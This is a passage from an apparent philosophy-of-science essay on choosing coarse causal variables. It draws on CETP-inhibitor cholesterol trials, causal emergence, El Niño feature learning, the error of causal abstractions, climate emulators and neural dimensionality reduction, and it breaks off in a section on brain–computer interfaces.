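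Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, tested torcetrapib, Pfizer's CETP blocker, on 15,067 patients, who took either the drug with a statin or the statin alone. After a year, patients on torcetrapib had HDL cholesterol 72.1 per cent higher and LDL cholesterol 24.9 per cent lower than at the start. But their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25 per cent higher than that of patients on the statin alone, and their death rate was 58 per cent higher. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the increases as 1.2 percentage points for events and 0.4 for deaths over a median of 550 days, or about 30 extra deaths among some 7,500 patients.

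*Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL rose from 49 to 83 mg/dL. LDL fell by only about 20, because the statin had already lowered it, so total cholesterol went up. Anyone who looked only at the total would have seen a warning sign, even though both changes looked like improvements.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury and increased levels of the hormone aldosterone. Giving the drug was therefore not an intervention on HDL in Woodward's sense, since it could affect the heart by routes that bypass HDL. The rise in blood pressure does not seem large enough to explain the result. In 2016 Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled trials of blood-pressure drugs and found that lowering the pressure by 10 millimetres prevents about a fifth of major cardiovascular events. By that measure, torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure would raise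 the event rate by about 13 per cent, but its effect on LDL should have lowered the rate by about as much, so the two together do not explain the 25 per cent increase. Barter and colleagues called the mechanism unknown and could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects are an unlikely explanation, because they would have had to cancel the large benefit expected from higher HDL before doing any net harm. This seems to me a better argument against the expected benefit than against side effects, since there was much less to cancel if raising HDL cholesterol does nothing for the heart.

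### What the later drugs did

European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure* reports that four more companies developed drugs that block CETP. Roche stopped dalcetrapib in 2012 and Eli Lilly stopped evacetrapib in 2015, both because the drugs did not work well enough. Anacetrapib reduced coronary events in a trial of over 30,000 adults, but its maker, MSD, decided in 2017 not to seek approval.

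| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | +72% | −25% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib | up to +40% | almost unchanged | no clear difference |
| Evacetrapib | +133% | −31% | no clear difference |
| Anacetrapib | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 9% fewer |
| Obicetrapib | +140% | −38% | large trial still running |

Dalcetrapib came closest to changing HDL alone, and *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports no significant link between the higher HDL and the number of events. Niacin, a vitamin, raises HDL by another route. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* reports that two trials that added it to statins found no reduction in cardiovascular disease or deaths.

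Anacetrapib did help, but its effect on LDL can account for the benefit. Kausik Ray, a specialist in preventing heart disease, estimates the benefit of such drugs using the rule that lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL cuts the risk by 22 per cent (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol by 17 mg/dL. If Ray's rule holds for that measure too, it implies about 10 per cent fewer events. The trial found 9 per cent fewer, so doubling the patients' HDL cholesterol apparently added nothing.

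Evacetrapib is harder to explain. It lowered LDL cholesterol by about 25 mg/dL, which should have prevented some 15 per cent of events. The trial lasted only about two years, which may have been too short. Or LDL cholesterol may be too coarse a variable. Each LDL particle carries one molecule of a protein called apoB, so measuring apoB is a way to count particles. ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's lipid lowering effect improves cardiovascular event risk* reports a fall of 37.8 per cent in LDL cholesterol but only 21.7 per cent in apoB. Obicetrapib seems to work partly by leaving less cholesterol in each particle. If damage to arteries depends on the number of particles, two drugs can lower LDL cholesterol equally and still differ in their benefits.

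Genetic studies also count against the idea that HDL protects against heart attacks. The CETP variants change HDL and LDL together, so they can't show which one matters. A variant that changes HDL alone is a better test. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied one in the gene for an enzyme called endothelial lipase. Carriers had about 5 mg/dL more HDL cholesterol than other people and about the same LDL. Based on the usual correlation, they should have had 13 per cent fewer heart attacks, but they had almost exactly as many as everyone else. In a 2025 poster, *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*, NewAmsterdam, the company developing obicetrapib, now also attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL.

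Regulators have done the same. When a committee of the European Medicines Agency recommended obicetrapib in July 2026, its *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) listed lower LDL cholesterol as the benefit and did not mention HDL, even though the drug more than doubles HDL. The European Commission approved the drug in September on condition that its makers supply the final results of PREVAIL, a trial that Veeva lists with 9,541 participants. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) expects an interim result in early 2027. The evidence so far is encouraging but limited, since only 123 people had a cardiovascular event in the two trials that ConsultantLive describes.

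Genetic evidence for a target doesn't guarantee that a drug acting on it will help patients either. Such evidence had long suggested that lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL, causes heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78 per cent in more than 8,300 patients, without a clear effect on their outcomes. Ray still thinks lipoprotein(a) is a cause, but suspects that lowering it helps only in some circumstances, perhaps before other treatments have reduced patients' risk. A gene variant acts from birth, whereas most of these patients had already taken other drugs for years.

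### Choosing the variable

In 2016, Woodward proposed several criteria for choosing variables. Setting a variable should have an unambiguous effect on the outcome, and it should be possible to set each variable in a model without changing the others. Total cholesterol fails the first criterion with respect to heart disease, and a model that includes LDL, HDL and their total fails the second.

Lowering LDL cholesterol has much more consistent effects than lowering total cholesterol. Ray counts five different ways of lowering LDL that have reduced cardiovascular disease. 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reports that inclisiran, which stops liver cells from making a protein that hinders the removal of LDL, also reduced cardiovascular events. Niacin, evacetrapib and torcetrapib are exceptions to this pattern.

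HDL is harder to classify, but Dong's account helps. For Dong, an intervention on X is well defined for studying Y if two conditions hold. First, X must have a reasonably definite effect on Y under ideal interventions, including ones nobody can carry out. Second, the available intervention must allow investigators to work out that effect. Total cholesterol fails the first condition. Torcetrapib may fail only the second, because its side effects make HDL's effect hard to isolate. HDL cholesterol may well have a definite effect on heart disease that is close to zero.

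Dong uses the same distinction to answer Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, two epidemiologists who argued in 2008 that interventions on obesity are not well defined. People can lose weight by exercising or by eating less, and the effects on their death rates differ. Dong replies that exercise may also prolong life in ways unrelated to weight. If researchers can measure that extra benefit, they can subtract it to find the effect of obesity itself, and the disagreement between studies would be no reason to abandon obesity as a variable. The torcetrapib example above shows how hard this subtraction can be in practice, since researchers did not know how the drug caused most of its harm.

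Hernán and Taubman preferred to specify the treatment instead of the variable that it changes. For cholesterol, this would mean asking about the effect of taking 60 milligrams of torcetrapib a day on top of a statin. The trial answered that question well without anyone having to decide what HDL does. But we can infer little from the result about obicetrapib, a different molecule with the same target. A doctor who refused to generalise beyond named treatments would have to ignore the evidence from five ways of lowering LDL when considering a sixth. Dong points out that coarse variables are useful partly because they cover many treatments at once, and are often easier to measure. How much ambiguity is acceptable therefore depends on the purpose of the study.

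Another remedy is to keep total cholesterol as the variable and average over the ways people change it. Spirtes and Scheines mention a version in which an investigator assigns probabilities to the underlying levels of LDL and HDL. Their invented figures show how much the result depends on those probabilities.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
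| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

The risk in the whole population is 48 per cent. Suppose a health service wants to set everyone's total cholesterol to medium. Weighting the two ways of doing so by how common they are in the population gives a risk of 61 per cent, so the policy looks harmful. Weighting them equally gives 45 per cent, so the policy looks mildly beneficial. An average can be right for a health service that knows which treatments its doctors will use, until a new drug changes the mixture. It doesn't help a patient, who will get one treatment with a risk of either 10 or 80 per cent.

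### Whether a coarse description can carry more causal information

In *When the map is better than the territory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse description of a system can carry more causal information than the most detailed one. He calls this causal emergence, and his theory of it uses equal weights.

His measure is effective information. To calculate it, one imagines setting the system to each of its n states equally often and recording what happens next:

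EI = (1/n) Σ D(effects of setting state i ‖ average effects of all settings)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A light switch that reliably controls a bulb has an effective information of 1 bit, and a dial with 256 distinguishable levels of brightness has 8 bits. If every setting had the same effect, the effective information would be zero.

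For example, a system might have four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with equal probability, and once in D it stays there. If the system is set to each state equally often, each state comes next a quarter of the time. Setting it to A raises the probabilities of A, B and C from 1/4 to 1/3 each, which gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and setting it to B or C does the same. Setting it to D raises the probability of D from 1/4 to 1, which gives 2 bits. The effective information is the average over the four settings, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or 0.81 bits.

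Merging A, B and C into a single state, "not D", gives a coarse system with two states. Each state always leads to itself, so the system's effective information is 1 bit, which is more than that of the detailed description. The difference is larger in Hoel's own eight-state example, where the coarse description has 1 bit and the detailed one has about 0.54. Merging states can also increase effective information in a deterministic system. In a network of six logic gates, it rises from 2.43 bits to 3, because many of the detailed states had led to the same result.

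The gain in the four-state system comes entirely from a change in how often the imaginary experimenter sets the system to D, which is a quarter of the time in the detailed model and half the time in the coarse one. If the experimenter sets D half the time in the detailed model too, and divides the other half equally among A, B and C, the detailed model also carries exactly 1 bit.

Hoel would not regard this as an objection. He compares a causal system to a communication channel, whose maximum capacity a sender can reach only with a suitable code. In his view, a coarse model is such a code, and it uses more of the system's capacity than trying every detailed state equally often. This sensibly explains why coarse variables are convenient for someone who wants control. But it means that the coarse model is a better list of interventions to try and contains no causal fact that the detailed model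 lacks.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's coarse variables can be highly ambiguous. Suppose that state C in the four-state system now leads to D 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise to A, B or C as before, while A and B still never lead directly to D. The effect of setting the system to not-D then depends on whether it is put in C or in one of the other two. Hoel defines a coarse intervention as the equal average of the detailed ones, so his model gives a 10 per cent chance of D, which is wrong for all three states. The coarse description still scores higher than the detailed one (0.76 bits against 0.69), so a high score does not guarantee that an intervention has a single effect.

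They also show that in Hoel's theory the result can depend on the order in which a modeller merges states and drops variables. The cholesterol figures can illustrate this with a hypothetical pill that always produces high HDL and low LDL. A modeller who works out the pill's effect and then drops cholesterol from the model gets a risk of 10 per cent. Another modeller first merges the cholesterol levels into a total. The pill now leads to a medium total, for which the equally weighted average risk is 45 per cent, and this remains the pill's risk when the modeller drops cholesterol. The two models give different risks for the same pill, although neither modeller has made an arithmetical mistake.

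Eberhardt and Lee trace both problems to Hoel's averaging and to the equal weights, which do not come from the system itself. Hoel defends the weights as working like a randomised experiment, because they stop the measure from depending on which states happen to be common. He accepts that merged states need not behave alike. With Renzo Comolatti, he reported in 2022 that more than a dozen other measures of causation also favour coarse descriptions in some systems, so the phenomenon is not peculiar to effective information. This does not solve the problem of the patient with the pill, however. Randomising over treatments gives the average effect of a random treatment, but doctors do not choose treatments at random.

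## El Niño as a coarse description of winds and sea temperatures

Total cholesterol is an ambiguous target because it lumps together states of the blood that affect the heart differently. One remedy is to group detailed states by what follows from them, and name the groups afterwards. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, applied this idea to weekly maps of wind and sea temperature over the tropical Pacific. Without information about past El Niños, their program sorted the temperature maps into four groups, one of which consisted mostly of El Niño weeks.

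However, the data came from observing the Pacific, not from changing the wind to see how the sea would respond. Beckers and colleagues later used the same case as the running example for a general theory of how inaccurately a coarse causal model can predict the effects of interventions.

### The rectangle that defines El Niño

In most years, easterly winds push warm surface water across the equatorial Pacific towards Indonesia, and cold water rises off South America to replace it. During El Niño these winds weaken, less cold water rises, and the eastern Pacific warms. La Niña is the opposite state, with more cold water rising than usual. El Niño returns every three to seven years and brings droughts to some countries and floods to others.

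The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration defines El Niño by a single number, the average sea surface temperature in a rectangle called Niño 3.4, which spans 120°W to 170°W and 5°S to 5°N. The Pacific is in El Niño if the three-month average is more than 0.5°C above normal, and in La Niña if it is more than 0.5°C below. People chose this rectangle and threshold, and have also used others. Chalupka and colleagues reasoned that if El Niño is more than a convention, a program should be able to find it from the relation between winds and temperatures alone.

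### Grouping maps by what they predict

The data cover 36 years, from 1979 to 2014, and come from a record made by fitting a climate model to all the available measurements. There are 13,140 wind maps and as many temperature maps. Each map is a weekly average on a grid of 9 by 55 points, and the wind maps show only the west-to-east component of the wind.

Their method, causal feature learning, has four steps:

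1. A neural network learns to predict each week's temperature map from the same week's wind map.
2. The program groups wind maps for which the network predicts similar temperatures. Two wind maps can look quite different and still end up together.
3. For each temperature map, the program checks how closely other maps resemble it among the weeks belonging to each wind group. Many close matches in a wind group mean that this kind of sea is common under that kind of wind.
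4. The program groups temperature maps that are about equally common under each kind of wind.

Ideally, two wind maps would be grouped together only if they gave the same probability for every possible temperature map. Estimating all those probabilities for maps with 495 points is very hard, so the second step compares only the average temperatures predicted from each wind map. This shortcut could group a wind pattern that always brings a mild sea with one that brings a warm sea half the time and a cold sea the other half. Chalupka and colleagues judged this risk smaller than the risk of estimating the probabilities badly.

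They asked for four groups of each kind. The table gives the approximate chance of each kind of sea under each kind of wind.

| Unusual feature of the wind | Cold American coast | El Niño | La Niña | Warm American coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

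The El Niño group appears only when the wind at the equator is unusually westerly, which fits the usual account of weakened easterlies. About three-quarters of the maps in that group were more than 0.5°C above normal in the Niño 3.4 rectangle. In the La Niña group, about 85 per cent were more than 0.5°C below normal. For strong El Niños, above 1.5°C, the article gives inconsistent figures, over half of the group in one passage and about a quarter in another. These shares measure how pure the groups are, not how many El Niño weeks ended up in other groups.

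Chalupka and colleagues call their choice of four groups "rather arbitrary", so they also tried other numbers from two to sixteen. With two or three groups, the program could not pick out El Niño and La Niña. With more than four, it mostly split the same two groups further. An ordinary clustering program, which groups maps by how they look, never identified the two states more precisely than their program did. When the researchers shuffled the weeks so that winds no longer matched temperatures, no group corresponded to El Niño, and the probability of each sea-temperature group was almost the same for every wind group. The groups in the real data therefore reflect a relation between wind and sea temperature.

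The stability of the groups is less certain. There are 13,140 maps, but each weekly average shares six of its seven days with the next. At the usual interval, 36 years contain only about five to twelve El Niños, so another 36 years might have produced somewhat different groups.

### Why a good predictor may not be a cause

The program grouped winds by the sea temperatures that accompany them. Predicting the effect of changing the wind would require grouping winds by the temperatures they cause. The two groupings can differ if a third factor (a confounder) affects both wind and sea temperature.

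Suppose a certain pattern of air pressure occurs in half of all weeks. It is rarely present under wind A, usually present under wind B, and present half the time under wind C. Under A or B, the chance of a warm sea is 60 per cent if the pattern is present and 10 per cent if it is absent. Under C, the chance is 80 per cent either way.

| Wind | Weeks with the pressure pattern | Warm sea when this wind is observed | Warm sea when someone forces this wind |
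|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 80% |

These winds fall into two groups when sorted by their effects on the sea. A and B belong together because changing the wind from A to B has no effect on the sea. An observer would separate them and count three groups, because the sea looks warmer under B, but that difference comes only from B's association with the pressure pattern.

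The causal coarsening theorem, which Chalupka and colleagues had already proved, states that the causal grouping is almost always a coarsening of the observational one. An experiment may merge groups that observation separates, but it will almost never split a group. The exceptions depend on coincidences. Suppose that under a fourth wind, D, the chance of a warm sea is 50 per cent whether or not the pressure pattern is present. Observation would group D with B, since a warm sea accompanies each half the time, but forcing D gives a 50 per cent chance of a warm sea and forcing B gives 35. A slight change in any of these probabilities would break the tie, so the theorem can exclude such cases.

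If the theorem applied to the Pacific, an experimenter could test one wind map from each group instead of thousands. Unlike total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL, no group would combine winds with different effects. Chalupka and colleagues even call this guaranteed for their wind groups.

That seems too strong. The theorem concerns maps with exactly equal probabilities, but a program that sorts 13,140 maps into four groups has to combine maps that are merely similar. Near-coincidences are far more common than exact ones. If the sea were warm in 50 per cent of weeks with wind B and 51 per cent of weeks with wind D, the program would probably group the two winds together, although their effects differ by about 15 percentage points.

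The proof also covers only systems without feedback, as Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge. In the Pacific, the wind changes the sea temperature, which changes the air pressure, which changes the wind again. Because the program compared winds with temperatures in the same week, we can't tell from its groups which changed first. The researchers proposed testing the groups in a detailed climate model by switching the wind from one group to another and checking whether El Niño became more likely.

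They also point out that, strictly speaking, coarse causal variables should almost never exist, because two wind maps would have exactly the same effect on the sea only by coincidence. Scientists who use coarse variables must be assuming that the effects are about the same, and the theory of Beckers and colleagues gives a way to measure how accurate that assumption is.

### Two routes to a coarse answer

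In this theory, a causal model consists of variables, an equation for each variable the model explains, and a list of allowed interventions. The model's context is everything it takes as given from outside. In the detailed model of the Pacific, the wind map depends on the context, and the temperature map depends on the wind map and the context. The coarse model has one variable for the kind of wind and one for the kind of sea. An abstraction map, τ, assigns a coarse state to every detailed state.

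The list of allowed interventions is necessary because many changes to the detailed model have no counterpart in the coarse one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The coarse model records only the number of votes in each of three groups of 33 and which side won. Running an advertisement is possible in both models, but changing the third voter's vote has no coarse counterpart. The other 32 members of the group can still vote either way, so the change doesn't fix the group's total.

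For an allowed intervention, there are two routes to a coarse prediction:

1. Carry out the intervention in the detailed model, work out the detailed result, and summarise it with τ.
2. Translate the intervention and the context into coarse terms, and work out the result in the coarse model.

The coarse model is an exact abstraction if both routes lead to the same answer for every allowed intervention in every context. If M is the detailed model and M′ the coarse one, i an intervention and u a context, and i′ and u′ their coarse counterparts, the condition is

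τ(M(u, i)) = M′(u′, i′)

For an approximate abstraction, Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between the two sides and take the largest value over all allowed interventions and contexts:

error = max distance[τ(M(u, i)), M′(u′, i′)]

If there are several ways to translate the contexts, the coarse model's error is the smallest that any of them gives. A coarse model with an error of 2 degrees is never more than 2 degrees from the detailed model's answer, as long as people make only the interventions on the list.

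The theory does not specify how to measure distance. One researcher may care about the sea temperature off Peru and ignore the rest of the ocean, while another does the opposite. The same coarse model can then have a small error for one and a large error for the other.

### A room with one sensor

Suppose a room has a temperature sensor in its left half. The detailed model contains the temperature of each half, and the sensor reads the temperature of the left one. The coarse model contains only the room's mean temperature and the sensor reading, and its single equation makes them equal. Someone then gives the instruction to set the mean to 20 degrees.

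| Temperatures set (left, right) | Mean | Sensor in the detailed model | Sensor in the coarse model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

If both ways of heating are allowed, the worst-case error is 10 degrees. If only even heating is allowed, the error is zero and the coarse model is an exact abstraction. The room and the equations are the same in both cases, so the difference in error comes entirely from which ways of heating are allowed.

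A different coarse equation could reduce the worst-case error. If it gave a reading of 25 degrees whenever the mean is 20, it would be off by 5 degrees for either kind of heating. No coarse equation can do better, because the same coarse instruction leads to two readings 10 degrees apart. The remaining error comes from using the mean as the variable, and only a finer variable, such as the temperature of each half, can remove it.

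Judging a model by its worst case can be too strict. Beckers and colleagues observe that people who set a room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit do not have in mind superheating one corner and freezing the rest. If the heater has a fan, the air will usually be mixed fairly evenly. They therefore introduce an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a coarse instruction. If uneven heating occurs one time in twenty, the average error in the example is

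0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 degrees

The original equation is much better by this measure than the one that gives 25, which is off by 5 degrees on average. So the better coarse model depends on which of the two measures is used, and a user has to choose a measure before choosing a model.

An average error of 0.5 degrees can also mislead, since each error is either 0 or 10 degrees. A third measure is the chance that the error reaches a given size. Here the chance of an error of 5 degrees or more is 5 per cent. If equipment beside the sensor fails above 25 degrees, this figure is more useful than the worst case or the average.

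These figures hold only while the proportions of even and uneven heating stay the same, as with the average over cholesterol treatments. If the fan breaks and uneven heating becomes as likely as even heating, the average error rises to 5 degrees, even though the coarse model is unchanged.

### Approximating first and abstracting afterwards

Beckers and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as an approximation followed by an abstraction. Physicists first replace real molecules with ones that lose no energy when they collide, then replace the energies of all the molecules with a single temperature.

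The order of these steps affects how errors carry over. If a coarse model is an exact abstraction and altering its equations then shifts its predictions by at most α, the total error is at most α. If the error of α is instead in the detailed model, before τ is applied, the error in the coarse prediction can be as large as kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies the difference between the two detailed results.

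This factor is harmless for an average, because if every temperature in the Niño 3.4 rectangle is wrong by at most 0.1°C, the mean is also wrong by at most 0.1°C. But if τ adds up a thousand values that are each wrong by 0.1, the total can be wrong by 100. A threshold can magnify errors even more. When 99 people split 50 to 49, a mistake about one vote can change the winner. Similarly, a mistake of 0.02°C can make a season that is 0.49°C above normal count as an El Niño.

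The temperature of a gas is an average, so random errors in the energies of the molecules mostly cancel, but errors in the same direction, such as those from ignoring the attraction between molecules in dense carbon dioxide, do not. The accuracy of the ideal gas law also depends on which interventions are allowed. For slow changes of volume and temperature in a thin gas, the law is an excellent approximate abstraction. If the allowed interventions include letting nitrogen through a valve with a pressure drop of 100 bar, the worst-case error in the predicted temperature is at least 25 degrees.

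Beckers and colleagues also prove that an approximate abstraction can always be split into an approximation followed by an exact abstraction, provided that each coarse variable summarises its own separate set of detailed variables. This means that some imaginary detailed system fits the coarse model exactly. For the room, that system has a sensor that responds equally to both halves. It resembles the fictional body for which Norton made v = gt exactly true. Such a system exists however large the error is, so its existence is no evidence that the coarse model is good.

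It is not always possible to abstract exactly first and approximate afterwards. It is impossible for the room because no equation that links only the mean and the sensor is exactly right for both kinds of heating.

### Which actions count as interventions

The theory compares one model with another. In a real experiment, someone also has to decide which actions count as the interventions in the model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that researchers usually leave this choice unstated, and that the choice can make a model impossible to refute. Suppose an action counts as setting a variable only if it has all the effects the model predicts for setting that variable. Then no experiment can refute the model, because whenever a prediction fails, a defender of the model can reply that the experimenter must have changed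 something else as well.

Jørgensen and colleagues consider several rules that avoid this circle. One rule is, roughly, that an action counts as setting a variable if it changes the variable to the chosen value, whatever else happens. They show that, under this rule, an abstraction that Beckers and Halpern's definition permits can turn a valid model into an invalid one.

Their example is a number that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and that an experimenter can set to any of these values. A model with this one variable predicts the effect of every action correctly. Now let τ rewrite the number as two binary digits, so that 1 becomes 00, 2 becomes 01, 3 becomes 10 and 4 becomes 11. The new model has two variables that don't influence each other, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the experimenter sets the number to 1, the second digit becomes 0, so the action counts as setting the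 second digit to 0. The new model then implies that the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but in fact it is always 0.

Beckers and Halpern can reasonably reply that their definition translates "set the number to 1" as "set both digits to 0", and that the new model is right for that instruction. Its list of allowed interventions does not include setting the second digit alone. But the equations are then safe to use only with that list, because anyone who saw two unconnected digits in a diagram would naturally assume that they could change one and leave the other alone.

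Beckers and Halpern's definition can also exclude a useful simplification. Suppose that two quantities have equal effects on a third, and that some of the available actions change both at once. A user who mistakes such an action for a change in the first quantity alone will predict the wrong result, but a model that contains only their sum will give the right prediction. The definition excludes this simpler model because the allowed interventions include setting one quantity alone, which does not fix the sum.

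Jørgensen and colleagues also argue that causal abstraction leads to an infinite regress. Under the theory, whether an action counts as a coarse intervention depends on the detailed model. The same question then arises about the detailed intervention, and answering it seems to require a still more detailed model. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where an experimenter can overwrite the value of a single unit and know which variable has changed. There is no such stopping point for the Pacific, where even "set the wind at this grid point" refers to an average over a week and over a square about 280 kilometres wide.

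In practice, scientists stop the regress by agreeing on a procedure, as they do when they specify the dose in a drug trial. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that successful research often works this way. Their argument is therefore more a reason to publish the procedure along with the coarse model than a refutation of causal abstraction.

### Learning the map and the coarse model

In the room example, τ was the mean. For a large system, researchers would like to learn a suitable map from data, but they do not yet agree on what the map should achieve. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that there is no consensus on which of several related definitions suits which situation, although they show that many of them are special cases of one general scheme.

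A map that works well in the background conditions in which researchers collected their data may fail when those conditions change. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions require a map to work in all possible conditions, which nobody could check from a finite amount of data. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) consider only conditions within a chosen distance of the observed ones, and look for the map with the smallest worst-case error. They also derive an upper limit for that error, which grows with the size of the disturbance in the detailed data multiplied by the size of the map, much as the factor k magnified detailed errors above.

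In one test, Felekis and colleagues used coloured images of handwritten digits, which the map had to reduce to 64 numbers. When they added heavy noise to all the test images, the average error was 215, compared with 471 for the best of the other methods and about 22,200 for a similar method without the protection. On data from battery manufacturing, the error was 297 against 320, but this difference means little because the results varied so much between interventions and samples. In the simpler simulated systems, the unprotected method was slightly better when conditions did not change. The upper limit on the error covers only changes in background conditions, although in tests the method also did better than existing ones when they altered the form of the equations or mismatched some of the detailed and coarse interventions. They still average the error over a fixed list of interventions,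 so a rare but harmful way of carrying out an instruction could go unnoticed.

The second advance is a method for learning the coarse model from detailed measurements alone, which Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) present in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. Researchers often propose a coarse model and then test whether the detailed system fits it, which is difficult when nobody understands the system. The new method assumes that the detailed variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, as thousands of genes might act through a few shared functions. Saulus and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a model of these factors is a causal abstraction of the detailed system.

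To identify the factors, researchers must also assume that each factor has some detailed variables that influence it and no other factor, and some that respond to it and no other. They do not have to know which variables these are. If the assumption holds, the data determine the factors up to simple changes such as renaming or rescaling.

The approach of Saulus and colleagues goes further than causal feature learning, which finds one coarse cause and one coarse effect after a researcher has decided which measurements belong on each side. Their approach could in principle find a whole network of coarse variables. But they exclude feedback, so their proof would not cover the winds and temperatures of the Pacific, which affect each other. The causal coarsening theorem does not cover them either.

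### Changing the sea and the air in a learned climate model

No one can rearrange the Pacific winds, but researchers can intervene on a model of the climate. They have recently begun to do this with models trained on atmospheric data. These run much faster than models based on physical equations, but matching past weather well does not show that they respond correctly to a change.

In 2025 Senne Van Loon, Maria Rugenstein and Elizabeth Barnes tested the Ai2 Climate Emulator, a learned model from the Allen Institute for AI. They warmed one patch of the simulated sea surface at a time and recorded how the energy leaving the planet changed. The resulting map broadly agreed with what physicists expect, although the emulator probably underestimated the response to the warming of recent decades.

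In a more demanding test, also published in 2025, Spencer Clark and colleagues changed the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. They connected the same emulator to an ocean represented as a layer of water that stores heat but has no currents. They trained it on a physics-based model's simulations of climates that had settled at the present level of carbon dioxide, at twice that level and at four times that level. They then used the physics-based model's results as the correct answers, as in the first of the two routes in the theory of Beckers and colleagues.

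At three times the present level of carbon dioxide, which was not in the training data, the emulator accurately reproduced the pattern of changes in temperature and rainfall. It also did fairly well when carbon dioxide rose by 2 per cent a year, which doubles it in 35 years. It followed the average warming at the surface and in the lower and middle atmosphere, but its simulated stratosphere changed in sudden jumps that made no physical sense.

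The emulator failed when carbon dioxide quadrupled all at once. In the physics-based model, the atmosphere warms gradually because the ocean takes time to heat up. In the emulator, much of the atmosphere switched almost immediately to its state under quadrupled carbon dioxide, and the planet's energy no longer balanced.

A likely reason is that in the training data, each level of carbon dioxide came with an ocean that had already adjusted to it. The emulator could therefore learn to treat high carbon dioxide as a sign of a warm world, much as an observer might mistake wind B for a cause of warm seas. This mistake is harmless in a settled climate, but it matters in the first years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide, when the sea is still cool.

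## Brain activity reduced to a few dimensions

Neuroscientists who record from many neurons at once, like the designers of the climate emulator, work with quantities that rise and fall together. These correlations let them summarise a hundred neurons in about ten numbers. The usual method of choosing those numbers does not account for what an intervention would change.

### From a hundred neurons to ten numbers

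Suppose an experimenter records two neurons, each with a variance of 1, and finds a correlation of 0.9 between them. A plot of one neuron's readings against the other's forms a narrow diagonal cloud. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal, where both neurons rise together, and only 0.1 across it, where one rises as the other falls. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions and ranks them by variance. Keeping only the first direction reduces each pair of readings to one number and retains 95 per cent of the variance.

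With more neurons, the first principal component is the direction in which the readings vary most, and each later component is the direction in which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the readings' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

The summary can mislead someone who intervenes on the two neurons. If an electrode raises the first neuron's activity by one unit and leaves the second unchanged, the one-number summary shows a rise of half a unit in both.

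In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta (2024) describes how such methods changed research on the motor cortex, a brain region that controls movement. Researchers used to interpret its neurons one at a time. Each neuron seemed to fire most before movements in its preferred direction, and adding up the preferred directions, weighted by firing rate, gave the direction of the arm's movement. Many researchers now interpret only the activity of the whole population. A recording of 100 neurons has 100 dimensions, but PCA and similar methods typically reduce it to about ten. Some researchers call these dimensions neural modes and regard them as the motor cortex's basic units of computation.

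### Remapping a cursor

*Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* gives two possible reasons why so few dimensions are enough. Most experiments use simple tasks, and an animal that makes only a few kinds of movement may produce only a few patterns of activity. Alternatively, the connections between neurons may make other patterns difficult to produce. The ten dimensions would limit what the animal can do if the connections are the reason, but would only describe the recordings if the simple task is. More recordings of the same task could not show which explanation is right.

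Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested this with a brain–computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into cursor movement. Two rhesus monkeys moved the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, using 85 to 91 neural units in the motor cortex. (A unit is the signal from one electrode, which may combine several neurons.) *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains that the recorded neurons are the interface's only input, and that the experimenters fully define how that input moves the cursor. Many unrecorded neurons would also help move a real arm.

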